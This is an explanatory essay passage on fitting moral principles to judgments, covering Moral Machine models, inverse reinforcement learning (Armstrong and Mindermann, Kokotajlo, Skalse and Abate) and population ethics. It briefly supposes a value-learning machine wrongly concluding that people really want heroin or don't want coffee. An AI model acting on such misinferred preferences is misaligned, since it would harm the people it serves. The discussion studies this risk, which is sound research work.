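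The hybrid went wrong when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and the alternative was to swerve into an animal crossing legally. Its penalties for swerving and for breaking the law added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal. In one such dilemma it predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30% did. The network predicted 27%. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favors humans over animals regardless of other circumstances, and another that favors the young over the old.

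The new principle about humans soon needed an exception, because people were less willing to save criminals. Later rounds added combinations of two and three features. After four rounds, the revised hybrid predicted as accurately as the network, and the weight of every feature was still readable.

Revising a model again and again to suit the same data invites overfitting, so Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 new participants and announced their predictions in advance. They tested three of the patterns they had found:

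- When the alternative was to save a dog, participants saved criminals 11–28% less often than other people. The difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.
- Participants mostly excused children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was crossing with them. This effect appeared in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it, and was absent in seven of the eight where they didn't.
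- Without a crossing signal, nobody knows whether a pedestrian is breaking the law. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants treated the uncertainty as halfway between legal and illegal. If it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost as if the crossing were illegal. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

As Dancy's holism would lead us to expect, crossing illegally counts against an adult more than against a child, and being human gives less protection to a criminal than to others. Yet a finite list of features and their combinations captured almost everything the network could predict. At least in this experiment, then, we can write down how people's reasons changed in strength or switched between counting for and counting against.

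Particularists can object that the experiment left out most of what they care about. The pedestrians had no names, histories or promises to keep, and the researchers chose in advance which features could vary. Even in this simplified setting, there were more than 11,000 possible combinations of three features, which shows how quickly context becomes unmanageable. The models also describe the combined judgments of people from over 200 countries, and a pattern may fit their average verdict without matching how any one of them decides.

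### What successful prediction shows about each target

If the aim is to predict people's next verdicts, held-out accuracy is the right test. It supports starting simple and adding complexity as judgments accumulate, but not a fixed preference for short principles. The hybrid, with 22 numbers, predicted better than the model with 3,000 when samples were small and worse when they were large. We also can't infer from accuracy on these dilemmas how well either model would predict verdicts about kidneys or broken promises.

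Two models with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly on particular cases. The revised hybrid was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the original overall, but the two made opposite predictions for some choices between a human and an animal. That difference would certainly matter to someone writing rules for driverless cars, though it may not matter to someone who wants a principle for ordinary cases.

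Accuracy is less informative about what people would endorse on reflection, because adding any stable tendency in their judgments makes a model more accurate, even if they would reject that tendency. Leniency toward children has a respectable defense, which Agrawal and colleagues take from criminal law: children often don't know that they are doing wrong. Giving athletes the benefit of the doubt and denying it to large people is much harder to defend. Adding either pattern improves the predictions. A model with readable features is still useful here, because we can ask people whether they accept each feature. People couldn't assess a network's 3,000 weights this way.

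Learning moral truth is harder still, because a learning method needs examples labeled with the correct answers. Harman and Kulkarni face the same problem when they consider whether statistical learning theory could improve jury verdicts. They would need to know which past verdicts were correct, and they wonder whether experienced judges could tell them. For moral questions, the equivalent would be a panel of ethicists, but philosophers showed the same order and wording effects as other academics. A model trained on their judgments would learn those effects too.

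For the same reason, the Moral Machine results can't refute Dancy's claim about morality itself. People's verdicts might follow a pattern even if the moral facts don't. But particularists usually hold that we often know what is right in a particular case. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that our verdicts follow a pattern and the truth doesn't, because a formula that matches our verdicts is correct wherever they are.

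## Can simplicity separate what people value from the mistakes they make?

Simplicity alone probably can't separate people's values from their mistakes. Any behavior is compatible with any values if we can assume whatever mistakes would connect the two, and some absurd combinations of values and mistakes are almost as simple as the simplest possible one. Researchers disagree about whether the correct combination might still be the simplest. We could instead assume something about what people value or how they go wrong, but a slightly wrong assumption can sometimes lead to a very wrong conclusion.

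### One slope, many explanations

In the running example, the answers about saving N lives rise with a slope of about 0.74 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the value of saving N lives is really N^a, and a mistake shared by all the answers changes the slope by b. The answers then follow

y = (a + b)x,

so they determine only the sum of a and b.

| a (values) | b (mistake) | Interpretation | True value of saving 1,000 lives |
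|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.26 | Every life counts equally, but the answers rise too slowly | 1,000 times one life |
| 0.74 | 0 | Further lives count for less, and the answers are accurate | 166 times |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | Further lives count for much less, and the answers rise too fast | 32 times |
| 0 | 0.74 | Saving many is no better than saving one, and the answers are entirely mistaken | 1 time |

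All four rows fit the judgments equally well. Three of them, including the absurd last row, have only one fitted number because the other is fixed at 0 or 1, so AIC gives those three the same score.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on this person's values. Suppose a rescue service can either save 100 people for certain or take a 15% chance of saving 1,000. If a is 1, the gamble is worth 150 on average and the certain rescue 100. If a is 0.74, the gamble is worth 25 and the certain rescue 30. Asking the person to choose wouldn't settle which option better fits their values, because the mistake that distorts their answers could also distort their choice.

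### Planners and rewards

AI researchers meet this problem when they try to build machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. They call the task inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be learned without that assumption. They describe a person with three objects:

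- A policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's behavior if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy π. For case judgments, the situation is a question and the action is the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so their argument does not depend on the data being sparse.

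Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning, and we want to know whether they value it. There are four possible planners: do what you want, do the opposite, always drink coffee, and never drink coffee. Combining these with two possible rewards (wanting coffee or not wanting it) gives eight pairs, four of which are compatible with drinking coffee. The person wants coffee in two of those four and doesn't in the other two. If all eight pairs were equally likely at the start, watching the person drink coffee every day would still leave even odds that they want it.

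A comment on Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more alarming version, in which a machine might infer that people don't really want coffee and drink it only because they can't wake up otherwise. It might equally infer that people really want heroin, since they would seek it out after trying it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

### How badly a machine could do

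The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a result about regret from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for machines that observe a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy π a machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The left side is the machine's regret under the reward function that is worst for it. The right side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

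Suppose a machine must serve either coffee or tea, and the drink the person prefers is worth 1 and the other −1. Serving the wrong drink has a regret of 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever drink the person prefers. No other policy has a lower worst case, so half the maximum regret is the best a machine can guarantee if it has no information about how people's behavior relates to their values.

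This follows from treating every possibility alike, as does the no-free-lunch result for prediction. In prediction, we can avoid the problem by assuming that simple patterns are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that assuming simplicity does not solve the problem for values.

### Three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as possible

They call three pairs degenerate:

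- The person values nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the person's policy regardless of the reward.
- The person values doing exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action they actually take in each situation and 0 for any other, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

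All three are compatible with any behavior. In the running example, the second describes someone who doesn't care about lives and only wants to give the answers in the table.

To measure complexity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest program that generates a pair. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's behavior.
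2. Apply its planner to its reward function. This produces the policy, so a short extra instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.
3. Add a few more instructions to turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs.
4. If the added instructions take at most c bits, the degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small, and rely on intuition for how small it must be. The instructions are short in ordinary languages. For example, a simple loop can pick the action with the highest reward.

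A similar argument applies to any pair of planner and reward function. If we reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner so that it treats each reward function as its negative, the two reversals cancel and the behavior stays the same. The complexity changes by at most c bits. So any plausible account of what a person values has a counterpart, about equally complex, in which the person values the exact opposite.

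Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their result about the degenerate pairs still holds if the measure of complexity also counts computing time, though for two of the three pairs the planner must have access to the reward function's program. Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because in each degenerate pair one of them is trivial. If the two had to be about equally complex, a different absurd pair could meet that requirement by using one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

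### What they proved and what they argued

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any behavior | Proved |
| The worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | Taken from Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair | Proved, if the language is reasonable |
| Reversing a person's values changes the complexity by at most c bits | Proved, if the language is reasonable |
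| The correct pair is much more complex than the simplest | Argued, and labeled a conjecture |

The conjecture matters because a gap of c bits can make a large difference in probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability and c is 20, the simplest pair could be about a million times as probable as a degenerate one. If the correct pair happened to be the simplest, a simplicity prior would then lead us to it.

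Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair correct if it agrees with human judgments about when people act rationally. One of their three reasons for expecting the correct pair to be complex is that it has to contain a great deal of detail about people's mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to give the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail because they represent people as either making no mistakes or making the largest possible mistake every time.

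Their second reason is that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians, for instance, gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Choosing one explanation therefore seems to require information about the judge that the behavior doesn't contain. Their third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one.

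In NIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee noticed the argument's weakest point, which was that the submitted draft assumed the complexity of people's mistakes without justifying it. The referee found the authors' explanation convincing after reading their response. The referee also thought that the no-free-lunch result added little to Everitt's and that the argument about simplicity was the paper's real contribution.

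### Could the correct explanation be the simplest after all?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that simplicity could separate the two. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behavior works by applying the person's real planner to their real values. The degenerate pairs are built from the behavior, so the shortest programs for them would contain that program plus a few extra instructions. Those programs would be slightly longer than the one for the correct pair, so a search that started with the shortest programs would reach the correct pair first.

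This is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Kokotajlo also thinks their three reasons for the conjecture don't support it. The correct pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate very complex behavior. It may also imply many facts about mistakes without being any longer, just as physical laws imply facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. And the fact that people haven't found a simple theory yet doesn't prove there isn't one, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

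He adds that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. One could instead say that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is "This exact history happens". This explanation is degenerate in the same way, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong responds to the comparison by saying that physicists can usually ignore alternative theories that make the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory on which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either. Two explanations of a person's behavior can also make the same predictions, but a machine that tries to satisfy the person will act very differently depending on which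 explanation it uses. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also ask what would have happened if something had been different. If the only law is that this exact history happens, the answer is always that nothing would have changed, so physicists also need the right division into laws and conditions.

Armstrong also defends the conjecture directly. The correct pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short of their values, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces both. That shortest program is longer than a program for the behavior alone, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behavior. Kokotajlo, whose hypothesis is that there is a simple way, objects that Armstrong assumes what he needs to show. Armstrong grants that there might be one, but says that the claim needs support and that nobody has found such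 a method, which he counts as evidence against it.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. "Find the shortest program that produces this behavior, then read off its parts" is a short method, and nobody has tried it because nobody can carry out the search. Reading off the parts is the doubtful step, because a short program for human behavior might resemble a description of the brain, with many interacting components and nothing labeled "values". Kokotajlo suspects it would. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should serve and which it should correct. So although he rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, he doubts that simplicity is enough.

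He does give a case in which simplicity seems to work. Someone claims to care about the poor, but gives little, gives only when others are watching and never checks whether the money helps. One could explain each fact by a separate mistake, but it is simpler to suppose the person wants to look generous, and many people would accept that explanation. It is less clear what the person would endorse on reflection. They might admit to wanting a good reputation and still regard their indifference to the poor as a fault.

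The reversed pair is harder to deal with. Kokotajlo points out that one can disguise any theory by reversing two of its parts so that the changes cancel, and that scientists can normally still use simplicity despite this. The disguised theory usually takes a few more symbols to write, but that depends on the language. For example, "Choose the option with the least suffering" needs no minus sign, whereas "Choose the option with the most value, where value is minus suffering" does.

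The choice of language also keeps mattering here, however much evidence we collect. All the compatible pairs predict the same behavior, so further observation never changes the odds between them, and any advantage the language gives one pair at the start is permanent.

### Assumptions that do the separating

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's values or how they act on them that observation alone can't supply. One example is the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that people do what is best for them apart from random slips. Another is that a particular effect, such as the effect of wording on people's answers, is a mistake. A third is that people are mostly right about when others are acting irrationally.

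These assumptions can be quite modest. Suppose the person in the running example also estimates the number of marbles in jars of different sizes, and those answers rise with a slope of 0.84 when the correct slope is 1. (These numbers are invented too.) If we assume that answers about lives lag by the same amount, b is −0.16 and a is 0.90, which makes saving 1,000 lives about 500 times as good as saving one. In the two simplest plausible accounts, a is instead 1 or 0.74. We can show that the answers about jars are wrong by counting the marbles, but there is nothing we can count to show that the lag is also a mistake when people judge the value of lives.

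Looking inside a person's head could help, but that too requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds those two cards. Both motives explain her call, though they give exactly opposite rewards in this hand.

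Reading the procedure Alice follows might help us tell what she wants. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, that would suggest she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below 50%, that would suggest she wants Bob to win. But this works only if we know which quantity in her head represents her chance of winning. Watching her play other hands would also help in practice, though Armstrong and Mindermann think we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret what other people do.

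They also note that people constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude from this that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. But this inference depends on the disputed conjecture. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, people might agree because they had all found roughly the simplest explanation.

### Can people identify their own mistakes?

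What people say about themselves is an obvious source of normative assumptions, but to treat it as evidence about their values, we have to assume that they are sincere and in a position to know. Someone who watches television every evening may say that they ought to be exercising, which seems to be evidence that watching television is a mistake. When a reader suggested using such statements during the debate about Kokotajlo's reply, Armstrong answered that speaking is also behavior. We can use a degenerate pair to explain the remark as easily as the television watching, by supposing that the person values making such remarks.

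Most people would accept that assumption in ordinary cases, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with question order, and other research showing that people overlook some of their own biases. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. They may have recognized a mistake or given in to a persuasive argument.

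In the running example, we could show the person their answers and ask whether saving 1,000 lives is really only 166 times as good as saving one. If they say "No, I should have said 1,000 times", that supports the account on which a is 1 and b is −0.26. If they stand by their answer, that supports the account on which a is 0.74. But the word "only" might push people toward the higher figure, so we would need to try several wordings here too.

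How much we can rely on such corrections depends on our goal. If we want to predict people's next verdicts, we don't need to separate values from mistakes, because the slope of 0.74 gives the same predictions however we divide it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, and attributing preferences to people to satisfy them. If we want to know what people would endorse on reflection, their considered corrections are close to what we are looking for, although we still have to decide what counts as good reflection. If we want moral truth, a correction is one more fallible judgment, and the person may have been right the first time.

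### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Any assumption about how people go wrong will be slightly inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which inaccuracies are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count an inaccuracy as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

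If we assume that people always act optimally, no inaccuracy is harmless. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(βQ),

where Q is the total reward the action leads to if the person acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. If β is 0, they choose at random. The simple models of the Moral Machine decisions had this form, with β set to 1.

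Getting β wrong does little harm. If someone picks one kidney patient over another 86% of the time, the difference in Q is 1.8 if β is 1 and 0.9 if β is 2. Every other difference also halves, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only kind of inaccuracy guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking.

The best policies are easier to preserve. The inference gets them right as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Many kinds of random error satisfy this condition, but shared errors may not. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, rewording the disaster question changed which program most philosophers chose. If one program is better, most philosophers chose the worse one under one of the wordings, and a Boltzmann model fitted to those choices would learn the wrong preference.

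Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked whether a small inaccuracy at least leads to only a small error. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and the same is true if the assumed effects of actions are slightly wrong. (The discount rate is the factor by which people value a reward less for each step they have to wait.)

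Suppose, for example, that we assume a discount rate of 0.90. A reward of 900 today followed by a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow adds up to zero, so we would predict the same behavior whether or not the person's values include this pair. If the true rate is 0.91, the pair is worth 900 − 910 = −10, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. Scaling up both numbers makes the effect as large as we like, however close the two rates are.

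Skalse and Abate also show that tiny differences in behavior can conceal large differences in values. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but a Boltzmann model gives them opposite preferences. This example is less worrying than it sounds because both people are nearly indifferent. Their values count as far apart because the measure of distance ignores how strong preferences are overall. The theorems also concern the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures, or a more probabilistic definition of success, might give weaker but still useful guarantees.

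Experimental results are more moderate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested inference with many models of human error taken from psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The running example behaves similarly. If we assume b is 0 when it is really −0.1, our estimate of a is 0.1 too low, and we undervalue saving 1,000 lives by a factor of two.

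A preference for simplicity can help once there is a reasonable model of people's mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2022) consider reward functions that are sparse, meaning roughly that only a few things carry any reward. Suppose a person's true reward function is sparse with a probability of 95%, and we always choose a sparse one if one fits the person's behavior. If our model of the person's mistakes is accurate enough to identify the right sparse reward function, we will find one equivalent to the true one at least 95% of the time. If only one kind of event carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm, because it doesn't affect which policies are best. But the 95% estimate has to be based on something other than the person's behavior, such as the arguments about evolution, culture and reflection, and those mostly suggest that people's values aren't sparse.

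## What happens when a simple principle is applied far from familiar cases?

Principles that agree on familiar cases can have enormously different implications in remote ones, and we can't use judgments about the familiar cases to decide which principle to follow there. In population ethics, some of our firmest judgments also contradict each other, so every principle, simple or complicated, conflicts with at least one of them. There are ways to act without settling on a single principle, but each has a drawback.

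### From a thousand lives to a million

The judgments in the running example stop at 1,000 lives. If saving one life has a value of 1, candidate A assigns a value of N to saving N lives, and candidate B assigns N^a, with a at about 0.743. (B's formula, y = ax, is a straight line only on the logarithmic scale.) At 1,000 lives, A's value is six times B's, but at a million lives it is 35 times B's, 1,000,000 compared with about 28,700.

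B fits the judgments far better than A, but that is little reason to trust the figure of 28,700. As with numbers and tallies, other principles match B exactly for every rescue of up to 1,000 people:

| What happens beyond 1,000 lives | Value of saving a million lives |
|---|---|
| Value stops rising | 169 |
| Value keeps rising as before (candidate B) | 28,700 |
| Value rises in proportion to the number of lives | 169,000 |

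All three have the same squared error. B has the shortest formula, so a simplicity prior favors it, but no judgment in the table could correct that prior if it were wrong. Physicists also extrapolate simple laws, but they can test the results. Newton's laws worked for planets as well as for falling apples, but experiments later showed they fail near the speed of light.

The effect of errors in the judgments also grows with distance from familiar cases. Fitting B to one wording instead of the other changes the value of saving 1,000 lives by a factor of five, and the value of saving a million lives by a factor of 29, from 5,400 to 153,000.

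### Theories that part company at the extremes

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) argues that moral theories behave like measurements that usually go together but diverge at the extremes. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness diverge in a similar way. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. A child might learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, but those cases don't determine which of the three measures the word refers to.

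Alexander thinks we learn morality from clear cases too. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might require us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might require us to spend all our time singing praise. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

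He adds that the comparison with strength is too mild. The person with the strongest grip still has quite a strong arm, but a believer would find the utilitarian's ideal universe abominable, not second best.

Alexander thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on our conception of it, since others can do what is right. But a realist still has to find out what is right, and has the same familiar judgments to work from. Agreement with those judgments is weak evidence for any one of the theories, because people probably wouldn't have taken a theory seriously if it had failed on the clear cases.

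The average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, is an exact example of this. Total well-being is the average multiplied by the number of people, so the total view and the average view always rank options in the same order when every option involves the same number of people. Even a million perfectly accurate judgments about such choices would not show which view is correct. The views disagree only when a choice affects how many people there will be.

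### The repugnant conclusion

Population ethics studies choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, on the total view, a large enough gain in numbers can make up for any loss in the quality of people's lives. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, worth 100 units each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this implication the repugnant conclusion.

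We could avoid it by rejecting the total view, but Parfit also found a paradox that affects every view. Beckstead presents it using three populations, and the table adds invented numbers for them.

| Population | Well-being per person | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| P+ | The same 10 billion at 100, and 10 billion others at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
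| Q | The 20 billion people of P+, all at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

Each of these judgments is plausible:

- P+ is not worse than P, because it only adds people with good lives.
- Q is better than P+, because it has more well-being and less inequality.
- P is better than Q, because once there are enough happy people, quality matters more than quantity.
- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then it is also better than the third.

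But if P is better than Q and Q is better than P+, then P must be better than P+, which contradicts the first judgment. No principle can agree with all four. On the total view, P is not better than Q, and on the average view, P+ is worse than P. Larry Temkin has developed a view on which A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

### An impossibility theorem

Beckstead admits that he doesn't find it deeply compelling that P is better than Q, and anyone who gives up that judgment escapes the paradox. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has looked for contradictions that are harder to escape. Arrhenius (2003), in *The very repugnant conclusion*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions. Informally, they are:

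- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If everyone in a population is equally well off, and better off than anyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** If we make everyone better off and add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good.
- **Non-Elitism.** If we make one of the best-off people slightly worse off, and this brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level, the result is at least as good.
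- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** If we make one person slightly worse off, and enough others go from lives barely worth living to excellent lives, the result is at least as good.
- **Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion.** The very repugnant conclusion is that, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people in torment, there is a better population made up of those tormented people and enough others with lives barely worth living. An acceptable ranking must not imply this.

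A simplified argument shows how the other conditions lead to the very repugnant conclusion. It assumes that those conditions hold no matter who else exists. It also assumes that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

1. Start with any population of people with equally excellent lives, and make them all slightly better off. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is an improvement.
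2. Make them slightly better off again, and add an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good.
3. Lower the best-off people in small steps, each time raising enough of the others slightly, until everyone has a life barely worth living. By Non-Elitism, the result is at least as good.
4. Make one person slightly worse off while raising enough others to excellent lives, as General Non-Extreme Priority allows. Then spread those gains thinly over the rest of the crowd, as in step 3.
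5. Repeat step 4 until the chosen number of people are in torment and everyone else has a life barely worth living.

The final population is better than the one we started with, which is the very repugnant conclusion.

One could object that no finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living. That would block step 3, but philosophers have adapted the theorems to choices with uncertain outcomes, where the assumption that such steps exist is no longer needed. Knutsson objects to a different premise. Most of the theorems assume that making people with good lives even better off can make up for someone else's suffering, and he thinks a satisfactory theory should reject such trades. He would therefore refuse to make a suffering person worse off in step 4 of the argument above. The drawback of his view is that it rules out making a suffering person even slightly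 worse off, however many others would gain excellent lives.

Similar conflicts arise outside population ethics. Beckstead describes a series of outcomes devised by Temkin, in which two people receive painful electric shocks for 9 years, four people for 8.1 years, and so on. Each step doubles the number of people and shortens the shocks by a tenth, which seems to make things worse. But after about 200 steps, roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people receive shocks for a fifth of a second each, which seems better than two people suffering for 9 years.

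None of these results favors simple principles. A principle with a thousand clauses can't satisfy all the conditions either.

### Deciding what to give up

Some philosophers would choose a principle for its simplicity even here. The total view satisfies all of Arrhenius's conditions except the last, and its defenders can argue that our judgments about enormous populations are especially unreliable. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, list several reasons to doubt these judgments. We can't easily grasp very large numbers, we may imagine ourselves as members of the happier population, and we may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Evidence for the problem with numbers comes from a study, cited by Beckstead, in which people would pay about as much to prevent 9,000 cases of kidney stones as to prevent 90,000.

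But distrusting those judgments only returns us to our priors, which needn't favor the total view.

Beckstead argues that since it took only a few philosophers to find these contradictions, there are probably many more, and the most we can hope for is "damage control", a theory that preserves most of our values. He therefore thinks we shouldn't penalize a clear and complete theory for having implausible implications in areas where every theory will have some. A vague theory may seem safer only because nobody can work out what it implies. His argument is a good reason not to reject a theory over a single counterexample, but some theories may still give up more of our values than others, and the theorems don't provide a way to compare these losses.

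Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favor. In curve-fitting terms, they no longer require the curve to pass through the intuition that the conclusion is unacceptable, but they leave open how much missing it should count against the curve.

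They agree for different reasons. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, or think the huge population could never exist. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that all the rival theories support the same climate policy, in which case their disagreement wouldn't affect that decision.

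Some commenters on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), a forum post about this joint statement, complained that the statement appeals to its signatories' authority instead of offering new arguments. One pointed out that 30 equally prominent people might hold the opposite view. Others thought it useful to repeat existing arguments that most of the field had ignored.

In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Ngo (2019) suspects that no theory gives acceptable answers to every moral question while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary distinctions. Our intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in much smaller groups, so we shouldn't expect principles based on them to work for problems on a vastly larger scale. An acceptable theory might have to leave some important questions unanswered, remain vague, or apply one set of principles when fewer than N lives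 are at stake and another above that.

Switching from A to B at N lives can have absurd results. If we used A for rescues of up to a million people and B for larger ones, saving 1,000,001 people would be worth about a thirty-fifth as much as saving 999,999. We could avoid this by leaving the question unanswered, but we may have to choose anyway. Ngo's own answer is to aim for lots of good things without trying to maximize any precise measure of them.

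Ngo expects realists to find it harder than anti-realists to accept that our values lack a precise theory. If moral claims are more like tastes than facts, this is no stranger than the lack of a neat principle specifying which foods someone enjoys. Asking what people would endorse on reflection may not fill the gaps, he argues, because there are many ways to idealize a person, and these could lead to very different values.

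### Bending the curve

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of a merely good one. Candidate A is fanatical if we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people is then worth a million, a thousand times as much as saving 1,000 people for certain. On B, the certain rescue is better, with a value of 169 compared with 139 for the gamble. But if the gamble could save 10¹⁶ people, its value on B would be about 770, so B is also fanatical when the stakes are higher.

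If we avoid fanaticism by saying that value stops rising at 1,000 lives, then saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of saving a billion. Beckstead calls theories that put limits on value "timid", and finds similar problems with them wherever the limit is. For example, they imply that we should take extreme risks when things are going to be very bad anyway.

The blog post *Against being fanatical* proposes keeping the simple rule of maximizing expected value but adding exceptions for fanatical cases. One such case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward, such as creating 10⁵⁰ happy lives, in return for something trivial. The post argues that nobody gives simplicity infinite weight. Even utilitarianism has several axioms, and hardly anyone would replace it with a theory that had only one or two and fitted far fewer of our judgments. A few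 judgments can therefore justify a more complicated theory if they matter enough.

The post compares this to threshold deontology, the view that we should follow moral rules until doing so has bad enough consequences. One commenter replied that threshold deontology at least makes clear what changes at the threshold, whereas the post doesn't define its graphs' axes or give a formula for the curve. The commenter also asked how anyone could smooth a curve that includes infinite values. The post's author concedes that the weights given to simplicity and to particular judgments may be arbitrary, but thinks philosophers already use such weights without stating them.

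The post is right that an added exception isn't automatically overfitting. In statistics, we can justify a bend in a curve by collecting more data near the bend, but here the only data are our reactions to probabilities and numbers we can barely imagine. It is also hard to say where the exception should begin. Suppose we repeatedly halve the probability of a reward and multiply its size by 1,000. Each change seems worthwhile, but after 40 of them the probability is about a trillionth of what it was. If we would refuse the final gamble, at least one of the changes must have been a mistake, and the exception as stated doesn't identify which.

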